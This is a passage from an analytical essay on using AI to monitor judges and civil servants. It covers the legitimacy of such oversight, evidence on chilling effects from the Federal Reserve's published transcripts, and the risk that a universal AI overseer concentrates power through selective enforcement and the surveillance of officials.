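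A warning system can move power in the same way even if the judge still signs every ruling. Suppose software predicts an eighteen-month sentence in one of Marin's cases and alerts the court's president when a sentence differs from the prediction by more than 30 percent. Marin can then choose anything from 12.6 to 23.4 months without having to explain herself. If someone lowers the threshold to 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 16.2 and 19.8 months. The law hasn't changed, but whoever set the threshold has narrowed what a judge can do without getting into trouble.

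In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey make the much broader argument that AI erodes expertise, isolates people from one another and "short-circuits" decisions. They mean that moral choices pass to developers, the rules disappear into the software, and staff no longer have occasion to argue about them. One of their examples of what could be lost is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a computer's warning of an American missile launch. The warning turned out to be a system error. Some of the failures they describe, such as AI inventing studies, may become rarer as systems improve, but the objection about short-circuited decisions would apply even to a system that made no mistakes.

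Schmitz and Bryson deny that this outcome is inevitable. They blame "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility gets lost, on design choices rather than on AI itself. They recommend keeping clear lines of human accountability, making sure that staff can verify the AI's work, and leaving AI out where it would harm an agency's legitimacy or long-term stability. Hartzog and Silbey are unconvinced by this framework because people under pressure to make money or finish quickly tend to weaken such safeguards. Both papers argue mostly from theory, so the disagreement remains open. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle, but Schmitz and Bryson concede that widespread use of AI could reduce that variety.

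### AI that decides and AI that watches

Most of these writers are discussing AI that decides, or helps decide, what happens to a member of the public. Hartzog and Silbey worry that people lose skills when they hand their work to machines. An AI that audits a court's accounts does none of the judges' work, so that objection applies only to the auditors. Hartzog and Silbey do mention one case of oversight, DOGE's reported surveillance of federal employees, but they present it alongside job cuts and a centralization of power, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm they attribute to the surveillance itself.

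The LawAI paper considers a future AI system that could entirely replace judges in deciding cases, and predicts that a court without human judges would have less democratic legitimacy. Legislators could then justify writing ever more specific laws, which would leave the court little discretion and eventually threaten its independence. Monitoring doesn't start this process in the same way, because it leaves the judges in place.

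Stone and Mittelstadt cover systems that automate decisions about people "either wholly or in part". This would include software that chooses which officials to investigate, but probably not software that only indexes judgments.

Of these arguments, Danaher's applies most fully to AI that only monitors. He defines "algocracy" as a system in which algorithms collect and organize the data behind decisions, and thereby shape how people can take part. This can include a tax agency whose software only recommends whom to audit. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns goods to any free shelf space. This saves time and reduces waste, but workers cannot find anything without the algorithm's help. An inspector who relies on risk scores drawn from a hundred databases would be in a similar position. She could check whether a flagged payment was improper, but might be unable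 to explain why the system flagged that payment and not others.

### Whether the public can contest it

Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He thinks taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine the factors a system uses to look for likely tax evaders, not just know its purpose, though they need not examine every technical detail. He says this is difficult because trade secrets and government secrecy hide many systems, machine learning models can be hard to interpret, and new algorithms are usually built on top of others.

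Secrecy is a problem for both AI oversight and human auditing, because publishing the exact triggers would help guilty officials avoid them. If a tax inspector announced which deductions made her suspicious, people would soon stop claiming them. So premise 3 is partly an objection to inspection in general, and most people accept some secrecy in inspections.

The premise also goes too far in saying that the public "cannot" contest AI oversight. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) suggests publishing stable principles on what a system will and will not do, sending plain-language reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and offering impartial review. An overseer could do all of this without revealing its exact triggers in advance.

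Such a review would let Marin challenge a false alarm, but not necessarily the measure behind it. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Its procedures may improve how Meta moderates speech, but they do not justify Meta's power to do so. Similarly, Marin could win every appeal against a warning and still have no say in whether departing from the average sentence is a fault.

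Whoever chooses the measure therefore needs the right to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of that right. Consent works poorly when the stakes are high, since a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use the software. Reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept may settle basic rights, but not details such as how many people to jail wrongly to prevent one more crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorization, which gives citizens equal influence over the choice. If a legislature openly debated what a monitoring system should measure, voted on it and could later repeal it, premise 3 would be false for that system. The premise would be much closer to true if a ministry bought the software and accepted the supplier's settings.

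### Making institutions easier to question

The comparison so far has been between AI oversight and an institution that the public can already understand and challenge. Caputo thinks US government agencies stopped fitting that description long ago. In his account, modern technology forces governments to rely on experts, but courts, legislators and voters cannot easily judge what the experts do. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and traces it to 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railroads. Judges could not work out what a reasonable freight rate was, and eventually settled for checking whether the agency had kept a record and given reasons. Almost a century later, Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during deliberations in *Chevron*, a case about air pollution.

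Because overseers checked procedure instead of substance, agencies learned to build records that would survive a lawsuit, and the records grew so large that few outsiders could use them. According to Caputo, government lacks "scrutability", meaning that outsiders can follow the evidence and trade-offs behind a decision and tell who is responsible for it. Earlier technologies helped agencies do more complicated things, but overseers still had to make sense of the results on their own.

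He describes several ways AI could help them. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, or receive an alert when an agency reads an old law in a way that expands its powers. A member of the public could ask how a proposed rule would affect her, and get an answer that cites the relevant documents. Someone refused a disability benefit could learn which medical evidence was missing, instead of receiving a standard letter. In each case, AI makes people outside the agency better able to contest what it does, which contradicts premise 3.

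Caputo also proposes rules for agencies that use AI themselves. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and changes, and would need a new public process for any update that in effect amended a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. He concedes that AI should not settle choices between values, because it could hide a political decision behind apparent neutrality ("values laundering"). He also acknowledges uncertainties, including whether politicians would permit any of this.

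His proposal seriously challenges the legitimacy argument, but it supports only some kinds of AI oversight. The AI answers questions from courts, Congress and citizens, who already have a right to ask them, and it doesn't rate or penalize officials. A good case for opening up agencies also doesn't automatically apply to a court's private deliberations. The benefits depend on how people use the tool, too. An aide who follows the citation and reads the page understands the rule better than before, but one who copies the summary into a memo is just trusting the software instead of the agency. Hartzog and Silbey would expect most busy aides to copy the summary.

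### Institutions with something to hide

Another reply is that an institution that hides misconduct has no legitimacy to protect. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had reputations as good corporate citizens until their misconduct became public. If an AI system exposed bribery at a trusted court, the court would lose only public confidence that it did not deserve, because the bribes had already damaged its right to be obeyed. Honest institutions may benefit from inspection, as Brazilian mayors did when auditors gave them a clean report before an election.

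This is a strong answer to anyone who wants to shield an institution to preserve trust in it, but it doesn't justify every overseer. Nobody knows before looking which courts are corrupt, so the argument supports inspecting all of them, including the honest ones that do have legitimacy to lose. A few corrupt rulings also don't invalidate the rest. In the earlier example, ten of the 3,000 rulings at Marin's court were corrupt, and people still had good reason to obey the other 2,990.

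Exposing a crime also does not give the overseer a right to hold its power. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The state was right to enforce them, but it remained illegitimate. Similarly, a ruling party's monitoring system might catch a judge who took bribes, but the party might still have no right to monitor judges.

### What people accept

Good results do not guarantee public acceptance. Abiri, who uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, points to social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organize, yet many users came to question why a few companies should set the rules. He draws on Tom Tyler's (2006) finding that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority explains it in a way they can follow and treats them neutrally and with respect. On this evidence, people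 would be more willing to accept an AI inspector's findings if it explained them than if it issued only a score.

Tyler's work predates AI inspectors, so applying it to them is an inference. Hartzog and Silbey cite a more recent study of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague. Afterwards, about half saw the colleague as less capable, and 42 percent saw them as less trustworthy. This suggests that careless use of AI reflects badly on the person who uses it, but it is little evidence about AI that checks work and finds real mistakes. People might well trust a judge more if they knew software had checked her financial accounts, but less if they knew it had checked her reasoning. Testing this would require showing people the same ruling with different kinds of checks behind it.

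### An AI that only publishes statistics

An AI could read the published judgments of Marin's court and release accurate statistics every month without recommending anything. The judges would still reach and sign every decision, so the source of authority in premise 1 would be intact.

Premise 2 is partly true even here. Suppose the statistics include each judge's average sentence. Last year Marin gave 80 robbers 36 months each and 20 thieves 6 months each, an average of 30 months. A colleague gave 20 robbers and 80 thieves the same terms, an average of 12 months. Both figures are accurate, but they make Marin look two and a half times as harsh as a colleague who gives the same sentences for the same crimes. Whoever decided to publish averages by judge and not by offense has some power over her reputation.

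But the public can contest these figures if the data and the method are open. A reporter, or Marin herself, could redo the calculation by offense in a few minutes. It would be much harder to challenge a figure for how far her sentences depart from a complex model's predictions, even if that figure were accurate. The case against publishing is therefore weak for simple figures about a whole court and strongest for model-based scores of named judges. France has banned some analytics of the latter kind.

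The public can also learn things about judges from statistics that it could not have learned otherwise. The LawAI paper describes research by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, bail decisions based on the model reduced missed court dates and new arrests by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from the data that judges pay too much attention to the current charge and too little to the rest of a defendant's record.

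The study gave voters and legislators a clearer view of the choice between jailing fewer people and preventing more crime, but it did not decide anyone's bail. The LawAI paper calls this clearer view "transparency of options" and says it may be more important than a judge's explanation of a single case. The researchers still had to choose which outcomes to count. If they had also counted the jobs people lose while in jail, different policies might have looked best.

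Publishing such figures does little to weaken a court's right to be obeyed, as long as others can check them and propose better ones. The legitimacy argument becomes much stronger once a promotions board starts using them. But judges may start ruling with next month's figures in mind even before that happens.

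## How being watched changes judgment and deliberation

A judge who knows that her rulings will be included in next month's figures may prepare more carefully. She may also avoid an unusual but correct ruling because of how it will look. That would be a chilling effect, a change in lawful behavior that occurs because people know or fear they are being watched. Economists explain such effects by saying that people want to look competent, that they focus on whatever is measured, and that a visible record makes it easier for others to pressure them. Much of the evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the public would eventually read its private discussions.

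### Why experts ignore what they know

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its result. Experts have a reason to make the right decision when others can see the result. But if others can also see the action, that can give experts a reason to do what a talented person would be expected to do, even when the evidence favors a different choice.

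Prat's numerical example works well with fund managers. Suppose each manager must buy shares in either a start-up or a utility, and only one of the two will make a profit. Each is equally likely to be the right choice. Half of the managers are skilled, but nobody knows which half, not even the managers. When the start-up is the right choice, a skilled manager's research always points to it. In every other situation, a manager's research is no better than a coin toss. Among 80 managers, the research would come out like this:

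| Manager and research result | Start-up is right | Utility is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, research favors start-up | 20 | 10 |
| Skilled, research favors utility | 0 | 10 |
| Unskilled, research favors start-up | 10 | 10 |
| Unskilled, research favors utility | 10 | 10 |

If all 80 managers follow their research, 50 make a profit. Of those 50, 30 are skilled, compared with 10 of the 30 who lose money. So if investors see only the profit or loss, a manager who wants to look skilled should try to make a profit, which means following the research.

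Suppose investors also see which shares each manager bought. Two thirds of the managers who bought the start-up and made a profit are skilled. None of those who bought the utility and lost money are skilled, because a skilled manager would have bought the start-up instead. In the other two cases, half are skilled.

Suppose a manager's research, which is right two times in three, favors the utility. If she follows it, investors will on average put her chance of being skilled at 33 percent (two thirds of 50 percent, plus one third of zero). If she buys the start-up instead, the average is 56 percent (one third of 67 percent, plus two thirds of 50 percent). She therefore looks more skilled to investors if she ignores her research. But once every manager buys the start-up for this reason, only 40 of the 80 make a profit, and investors can no longer tell who is skilled.

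This result depends on skill showing up mainly in one of the two choices. If skilled managers also recognized at least 75 percent of the cases where the utility was the right choice, they would follow their research even when investors were watching, and investors would learn more about them. So Prat's argument supports secrecy only where one kind of decision looks much cleverer, or much safer, than the other.

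In Prat's model, only the fear of visible failure discourages conformity. The manager who buys the wrong shares will probably lose money, and investors will notice. If they could see her purchases but not her results, she would have even less reason to rely on her own research. Prat therefore expects governments to reveal decisions only once people can judge the consequences, and notes that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. But showing consequences can also do harm. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden find that it can push an expert towards the option most likely to be right, even when a mistake in that direction would do much more harm than the opposite mistake. For example, a safety inspector might approve a plant that is probably safe, despite a small risk of disaster that should have stopped him.

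Court judgments are hard to evaluate because later events rarely show whether they were right. Software that compares a judge's sentences with a prediction shows her superiors what she did, but not whether she was right. If they treat a typical sentence as a sign of competence, she has a reason to give one even when something she heard in court points to a different sentence.

### How effort moves to what is measured

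Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why a fixed wage can be better than the pay for results that economists often recommend, even when an employer has good, objective measures of output. Most jobs involve several tasks, and when one of them is rewarded, a worker who spends time on the others gives up some of that reward.

Suppose Marin, a judge, works 40 hours a week and spends four hours on each of ten cases. Her court then starts promoting judges based on how many cases they close. She can close 20 by spending two hours on each. The count is accurate, but she now reads half as much of each file. The court could reward speed less, or find a way to measure careful reading too. AI makes the second option more tempting, because software can count citations, measure the length of a judgment and log how long she has each document open. But more measures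 help only if they capture the work that matters, and she could leave a document open while doing something else.

Chilean law encourages public bodies to buy through competitive auctions instead of contracting directly with a supplier of their choice, but procurement audits had the opposite effect. An auction has more rules, so auditors who follow the standard protocol have more to check and are more likely to find a fault. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared public bodies just above and just below a cut-off in the national comptroller's scoring rule for choosing whom to audit. They found that audits led to fewer auctions and more direct contracts. Even an honest official might prefer the procedure that gives auditors less to criticize.

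In Olken's Indonesian villages, officials similarly turned to hiring relatives, which the auditors did not check. The Chilean case is more troubling in one respect, because the audits discouraged a procedure meant to prevent favoritism. An AI system could repeat the mistake, since an auction produces far more documents to search than a direct contract does. Its designers would have to compare the risk in each kind of purchase, not the number of irregularities.

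In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied how monitoring affects ordinary public work, using engineers' assessments of more than 4,700 projects in Nigeria and a survey of management in the 63 civil service organizations responsible for them. Completion rates were 18 percent higher in organizations that gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy, roughly the difference between an average organization and one that just makes the top sixth. Completion rates were 14 percent lower in organizations that scored one standard deviation higher on practices involving incentives and monitoring.

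One explanation is that officials who have to satisfy a monitor cannot adapt when a project runs into trouble. But the management styles were not randomly assigned, and organizations with difficult projects or unreliable staff may have adopted more monitoring for that reason. The survey measure also combines monitoring with incentives, so it can't isolate the effect of monitoring alone. The study is a reason to doubt that more monitoring always improves performance, but it does not overturn the randomized evidence that audits can reduce theft.

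### How secrecy can prevent corruption

The secret ballot makes corruption harder, although secrecy usually makes it easier. If nobody can verify a vote, a voter can take a candidate's money and support someone else, so the candidate has little reason to pay. Threats fail for the same reason. This works only if voters can't prove how they voted even when they want to, which is why many countries restrict photographs of marked ballots.

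Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, studied a 1958 reform that gave Chile an effective secret ballot. Before the reform, right-wing parties, which had traditional ties to landowners, had much more support where more rural workers depended on a landlord. Afterwards, that difference disappeared. Many workers had evidently been voting as their landlords wished.

A panel of judges that publishes a joint ruling without revealing individual votes gets some of the same protection. If someone bribes one of five judges and still loses his case, he cannot easily tell whether she argued for him and was outvoted or voted against him. He could offer to pay only if he wins, but he would then be paying for a result that one judge can't guarantee. The protection disappears when a judge sits alone, because the ruling reveals her vote.

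Secret voting also prevents people from knowing how judges and legislators use power on their behalf, which they have good reasons to want to know. An ordinary voter, by contrast, acts for himself and owes nobody an explanation. The argument for secret ballots is strongest where the people most able to exploit a record of votes are more dangerous than the officials it would expose.

### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

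The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. When all its seats are filled, seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks take part in the discussion, but only 12 of these 19 members vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, each with a five-year delay.

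Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew it would become public. Greenspan expected publication to make the meetings worse. He told Congress that members would not speak freely if their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" were going to be published. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which Prat quotes, the US Supreme Court had similarly reasoned that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The court still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes.

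Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested Greenspan's prediction on meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate, and the other members then responded. After 1993 they were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after Meade and Stasavage accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives counts from the same data, leaving out 1993. Voting members spoke against the chairman's proposal 48 times out of 325 in the four earlier years (15 percent) and 27 times out of 320 in the four later ones (8 percent). Governors' objections fell from 17 to 5. The decline does not seem to reflect easier decisions, since the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

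However, publishing the transcripts may not explain the whole decline. Dissenting votes also fell, from 35 to 13, although the Fed had published votes all along. Meade and Stasavage found no effect of the transcripts on votes after controlling for other influences, which suggests that something else was also making the committee more agreeable. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, point out that moderate members joined during those years and that Greenspan may have sought more agreement.

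### Better preparation and less debate

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as harm. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They also separated the first part of each meeting, when members gave their prepared views of the economy, from the debate about interest rates that followed.

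The policy debate became more scripted. On average, each member made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, but spoke 30 percent more words and used 45 percent more numbers. Some of this could have come from changes in the economy, or from the light editing the Fed began applying to transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have more to gain from impressing people, so publicity should affect them more.

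In the discussion of the economy, newcomers started to use more numbers and raise a wider range of topics than veterans did. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about half of the earlier average, which would be expected if newcomers were preparing more. In the policy debate, though, they asked fewer questions, stayed closer to the topics others raised and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

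To see which change mattered more, the researchers measured how much members' topics reappeared in their colleagues' later remarks. Newcomers' influence on their colleagues, including Greenspan, rose after 1993. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But their measure doesn't show that newcomers were right more often, and a colleague may pick up a topic because it is safe or because it is useful.

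Gardner and Woolley measured deliberation differently, using the share of sentences that contained words associated with reasoning in all transcripts from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3 percent before the change to 18.6 percent after it. Most of the increase dated from Greenspan's appointment in 1987, and once they accounted for leadership and other factors, the change had no significant effect. This is evidence against Greenspan's fear that argument would disappear. But a prepared speech can contain many reasoning words without anyone responding to it, so debate could still have become less open.

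Publicity can reduce disagreement and still improve decisions. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) analyzed 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It estimated how often members' recommendations suited the state of the economy, using a model of what they knew, what they preferred and how much they cared about their reputations. Publicity reduced disagreement but made correct recommendations more likely overall, although it helped only in recessions and did harm in booms.

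In their account, members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates. Some of the lost dissent would then have been bias that the committee didn't need. A less welcome effect of publicity was that the regional presidents' recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own districts more closely. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about which policy was correct, but unlike counts of dissent, they bear on the quality of decisions.

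### Where the argument goes

A committee can also keep its disagreements private by having them outside the recorded meeting. Swank and colleagues argue that published transcripts encourage members to settle matters in advance and then present a united front. Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor from 1996 to 2002, said discussions at the governors' Monday meeting, the day before the full committee met, were much freer than the prepared speeches that followed. The regional presidents did not attend on Monday. If the real debate moves to such a meeting, the published transcript leaves it out, and the members who weren't there have less chance to change anyone's mind.

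Consistent with this account, Lähner (2014), in *Inconsistent voting behavior in the FOMC*, found that members spoke against the chairman's proposal but then voted for it in 7.1 percent of votes before the change and 4.5 percent from November 1993 to 2008. Members may have settled their differences beforehand or kept them to themselves. Private talks beforehand cannot explain everything, however, because Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan in private.

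Judges also disagree more in private than in public. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s that found justices dissented in 9 percent of official decisions but in 40 percent of votes at their private conferences. An AI system that read only the published opinions would have missed most of that disagreement. One that read the conference notes might have found it, but justices who knew about the system might have disagreed less openly or stopped taking notes.

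### Publicity and confidential review

The Federal Reserve studies are about publicity, and confidential review may work differently. Committee members had always spoken in front of Greenspan, the most powerful person on the committee. Starting in 1993, they knew that outsiders would also be able to read the discussion five years later, when some members would have left. An AI system that reports privately to a judge's superior would do almost the reverse, keeping the public out but giving fast, detailed information to someone with power over the judge's career.

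Confidential review avoids some of the dangers of publicity. A lobbyist cannot use a report he never sees, and a judge need not worry that a clumsy remark in a draft will end up in a newspaper. But she still has to worry about what her reviewer thinks. Prat describes a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a supervisor checks a worker's report against some evidence of her own. The worker then shades the report towards what he thinks the supervisor already believes. The public is harder to please in this way than a single superior because its members hold many different views.

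The Fed had internal pressure long before the transcripts became public. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that young presidents with careers to build and families to feed tended to oppose the governors more moderately. The Nigerian evidence is also closer to confidential review, since it concerns how organizations manage their own staff. Neither source shows whether a private reviewer causes more or less conformity than the public would. That probably depends on whether the reviewer can affect careers. Marin has no reason to impress anyone if only she sees the feedback, but she does if it goes to her court's president. The same would be true of the Chinese judges who must justify departing from software recommendations.

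### What AI monitoring adds

Experiments suggest that people behave differently when they think an AI system is judging them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them emphasized their analytical qualities more, and their intuition and emotions less, than people who expected a human assessor. They did so because they believed, without being told, that AI values analysis more. If judges reacted the same way, they might write about mercy or a witness's manner less often, even if the system took neither into account.

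Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, asked people to come up with ideas while either a person or what they believed to be an AI monitored them. In two experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, those under AI surveillance criticized it more and performed worse than those monitored by a person. In a third, 814 people imagined working in a call center. They felt less loss of autonomy, and were less inclined to resist, when the AI monitored them to help them improve rather than to evaluate them. The tasks were short and the stakes were low. Judges or officials might get used to a system over several years, but they would also have much more to lose from a bad assessment.

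AI monitoring can also be continuous. Fed members knew which meetings were taped and could talk elsewhere, but software that reads drafts, messages and call transcripts leaves officials fewer places to try out a tentative idea. Some discussion would move to unrecorded conversations, as it seems to have done at the Fed, and people who are rarely in the building would miss it. If officials had to record those conversations too, some would probably stop raising ideas they were unsure about. One advantage of continuous monitoring over occasional checks is that a single odd remark counts for less among thousands, but only if reviewers look at the whole record and not just the remarks the software flags.

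Software can also estimate views a person never stated openly. Hansen and colleagues used the topics a member discussed to estimate how likely that member was to voice dissent. In *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran used language software to extract members' policy positions, emotions and degree of collaboration from Fed transcripts. Similar tools could weaken the protection of a secret vote, even if their estimates are often wrong.

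Suppose someone offers a panel member a bribe of size b and pays only if software guesses that she voted as he asked. Let a be the chance that the guess is right. She can expect a × b if she complies and (1 − a) × b if she doesn't, so complying is worth an extra

(2a − 1) × b

Suppose a man promises a voter 10,000 if software concludes that she voted as he asked. If the software is right 80 percent of the time, she can expect 8,000 for complying and 2,000 for defying him. She gains 6,000 by complying, which is 60 percent of what she would gain if he could see her vote. If the software does no better than a coin toss, she gains nothing by complying. A rule that hides votes but lets software read drafts and notes may therefore give less protection than it seems to, especially if the findings leak.

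Finally, AI makes old records much easier to use. Gardner and Woolley think that the Fed's five-year delay in publishing transcripts was enough to protect its deliberations, and the Bank of England chose eight years for its own. A delay protects members from immediate pressure over a decision. It does less for a junior judge who hopes to reach a higher court in twenty years, when someone could take only seconds to search everything she ever wrote, using software that did not exist when she wrote it. Deleting drafts and notes on a fixed schedule would protect her better than a delay, though it would also destroy evidence if a colleague were taking bribes.

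## Whether universal AI oversight concentrates power

A searchable archive of everything a judge has written gives power to whoever can search it. An overseer that held such an archive for every institution in a country could put pressure on the people whose job is to restrain it. This worry about concentrated power would remain even if the overseer caught a great deal of corruption. The argument has three premises:

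1. Whoever reads every institution's records gains leverage over its members, through selective enforcement, blackmail and the prediction of dissent.
2. A few people can control an AI overseer, because it needs no large staff who might refuse.
3. Checks and balances require that no branch of government hold such leverage over the others.

If all three are true, putting every institution under one AI overseer would weaken the checks that keep a government within the law. The argument applies even if all of the overseer's findings are accurate.

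### Leverage from small offenses

Nearly everyone breaks a rule occasionally. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points out that pervasive police surveillance could produce grounds for arresting almost anyone in an area, if only for speeding or jaywalking. A government could then choose its targets for political reasons. Officials also commit minor offenses, such as declaring a gift late or claiming a meal under the wrong heading. Most of these offenses go unnoticed today because they are not worth an investigator's time.

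Suppose a president has 48 votes in a 100-member legislature and needs 51. Software searches the members' records and finds small but genuine violations by 60 of them, at the same rate among supporters and opponents. About 31 of the 52 opponents could now be charged, and the president needs to win over only three. If prosecutors charged all 60, neither side would gain much. The president's leverage comes from choosing whom to charge, even if every accusation is true.

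A threat to reveal something works only while it is secret. Brazil's comptroller publishes its audits, which leaves little room for private threats to mayors. Requiring an AI overseer to publish all its findings would similarly limit blackmail over offenses. But an overseer that reads officials' messages will also come across illnesses, debts and affairs, which break no rule but can still embarrass people. The requirement would not work for these, because publishing them would do the harm that a blackmailer threatens.

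Predicting dissent is harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a 99 percent accurate system scanning a million people, ten of whom threaten the regime. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, just as a search for rare corruption mostly flags honest officials. They argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed opponents, partly because people change their behavior once they know what the system looks for and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also reject the assumption that AI simply favors autocrats.

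Inside a government, however, opponents may be common. Suppose 30 percent of 10,000 officials privately dislike the president. A detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 2,400 opponents and 350 other people, so 87 percent of its flags would be right. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule where it identifies known people in controlled settings, and a ministry whose staff log in by name is closer to such a setting than a city street is. Their objection applies again if the president wants to find the one official in a thousand who will leak a document.

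A ruler may not need an accurate system. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because someone might be watching. They consider this control fragile because people who pretend to be loyal also hide their discontent from the ruler, and because fear can turn to anger when the system visibly fails. Until then, though, officials may stay quiet. Whoever controls a system can also ignore what it was built to measure. During a 2022 banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from traveling to a protest by turning their phone health codes red, as if the depositors were an infection risk.

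### How few people an overseer needs

Suppose a president wants someone to read the messages of 100,000 officials, who each write 40 a day. If one person can read 1,000 messages a day, the job would take 4,000 people. Any of them could refuse, warn the officials or call a reporter. An AI system could do the same reading with a small technical staff.

Tokson argues that automating policing reduces the number of people a commander has to win over and can remove the employees who might have become whistleblowers. He is writing about cameras and robots on city streets, but the reasoning applies at least as well to reading files, which requires no physical force. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025) similarly argues that, across government as a whole, replacing an AI system or changing its rules would be much easier than replacing tens of thousands of officials.

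One objection is that the overseer still depends on other people to hand over the data and to act on the findings by dismissing an official or bringing a charge. Each of them can refuse. How much this protects against concentrated power depends on whether civil servants can still risk refusing once AI is monitoring them.

### Civil servants as a check

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants are a neglected source of democratic resilience. They have some freedom in how they carry out instructions, and when a leader abuses state power they can delay, leak or refuse to cooperate. They can do this because politicians cannot fully observe what officials want or do. According to Nagawa, AI is making officials easier to observe. States are collecting more data on their staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems,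 so an illiberal leader can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. She concludes that the laws protecting officials' autonomy need to change.

The deterrence model that explains why audits reduce theft also supports her argument. Suppose an official has evidence that a minister gave an illegal order. Exposing it is worth 10,000 to the official, and the penalty if the minister identifies her is equivalent to losing 100,000. She will leak the evidence if her chance of being caught is 5 percent but not if it is 15 percent. A corrupt colleague offered a bribe of 10,000 and facing the same penalty would make the same choices. Monitoring that raises the chance of detection for both will therefore deter the whistleblower as well as the bribe-taker, unless the overseer cannot or will not punish whistleblowers.

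An elected government can reply that nobody voted for the civil service. An official who quietly delays a lawful policy because she dislikes it is obstructing what voters chose. Schneier on Security acknowledges that AI could help new leaders carry out their electorate's wishes quickly. Nagawa's case is much stronger when orders are illegal or attack democracy. But software that searches for hostility to a president will flag both officials who dislike his tax policy and those who refused to break the law for him.

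Officials who refuse openly need job security more than secrecy. In 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* removed that security from the heads of independent agencies. The ruling "reshapes our government", Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent quoted in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026). But in October a federal judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's claim that the main civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Where the law protects officials less, it matters more that their superiors cannot see everything they do.

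### Searches for disloyal officials

At least two US government teams have reportedly tried to use AI to find disloyal staff. The first was DOGE. Reuters reported in April 2025 that DOGE's monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency included Microsoft Teams. Trump appointees there reportedly told managers that DOGE was looking for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. Another source had heard that it was searching for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". Reuters could not confirm that the AI was in use. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions, and the agency's reply did not directly address monitoring.

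DOGE itself was hard to inspect. Its staff reportedly communicated on Signal, which can be set to delete messages automatically. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered DOGE to start giving records to a watchdog group, but the group had received none by the time of the Reuters story. EPIC, a US privacy group, filed freedom of information requests to learn who was monitoring federal workers and with what systems.

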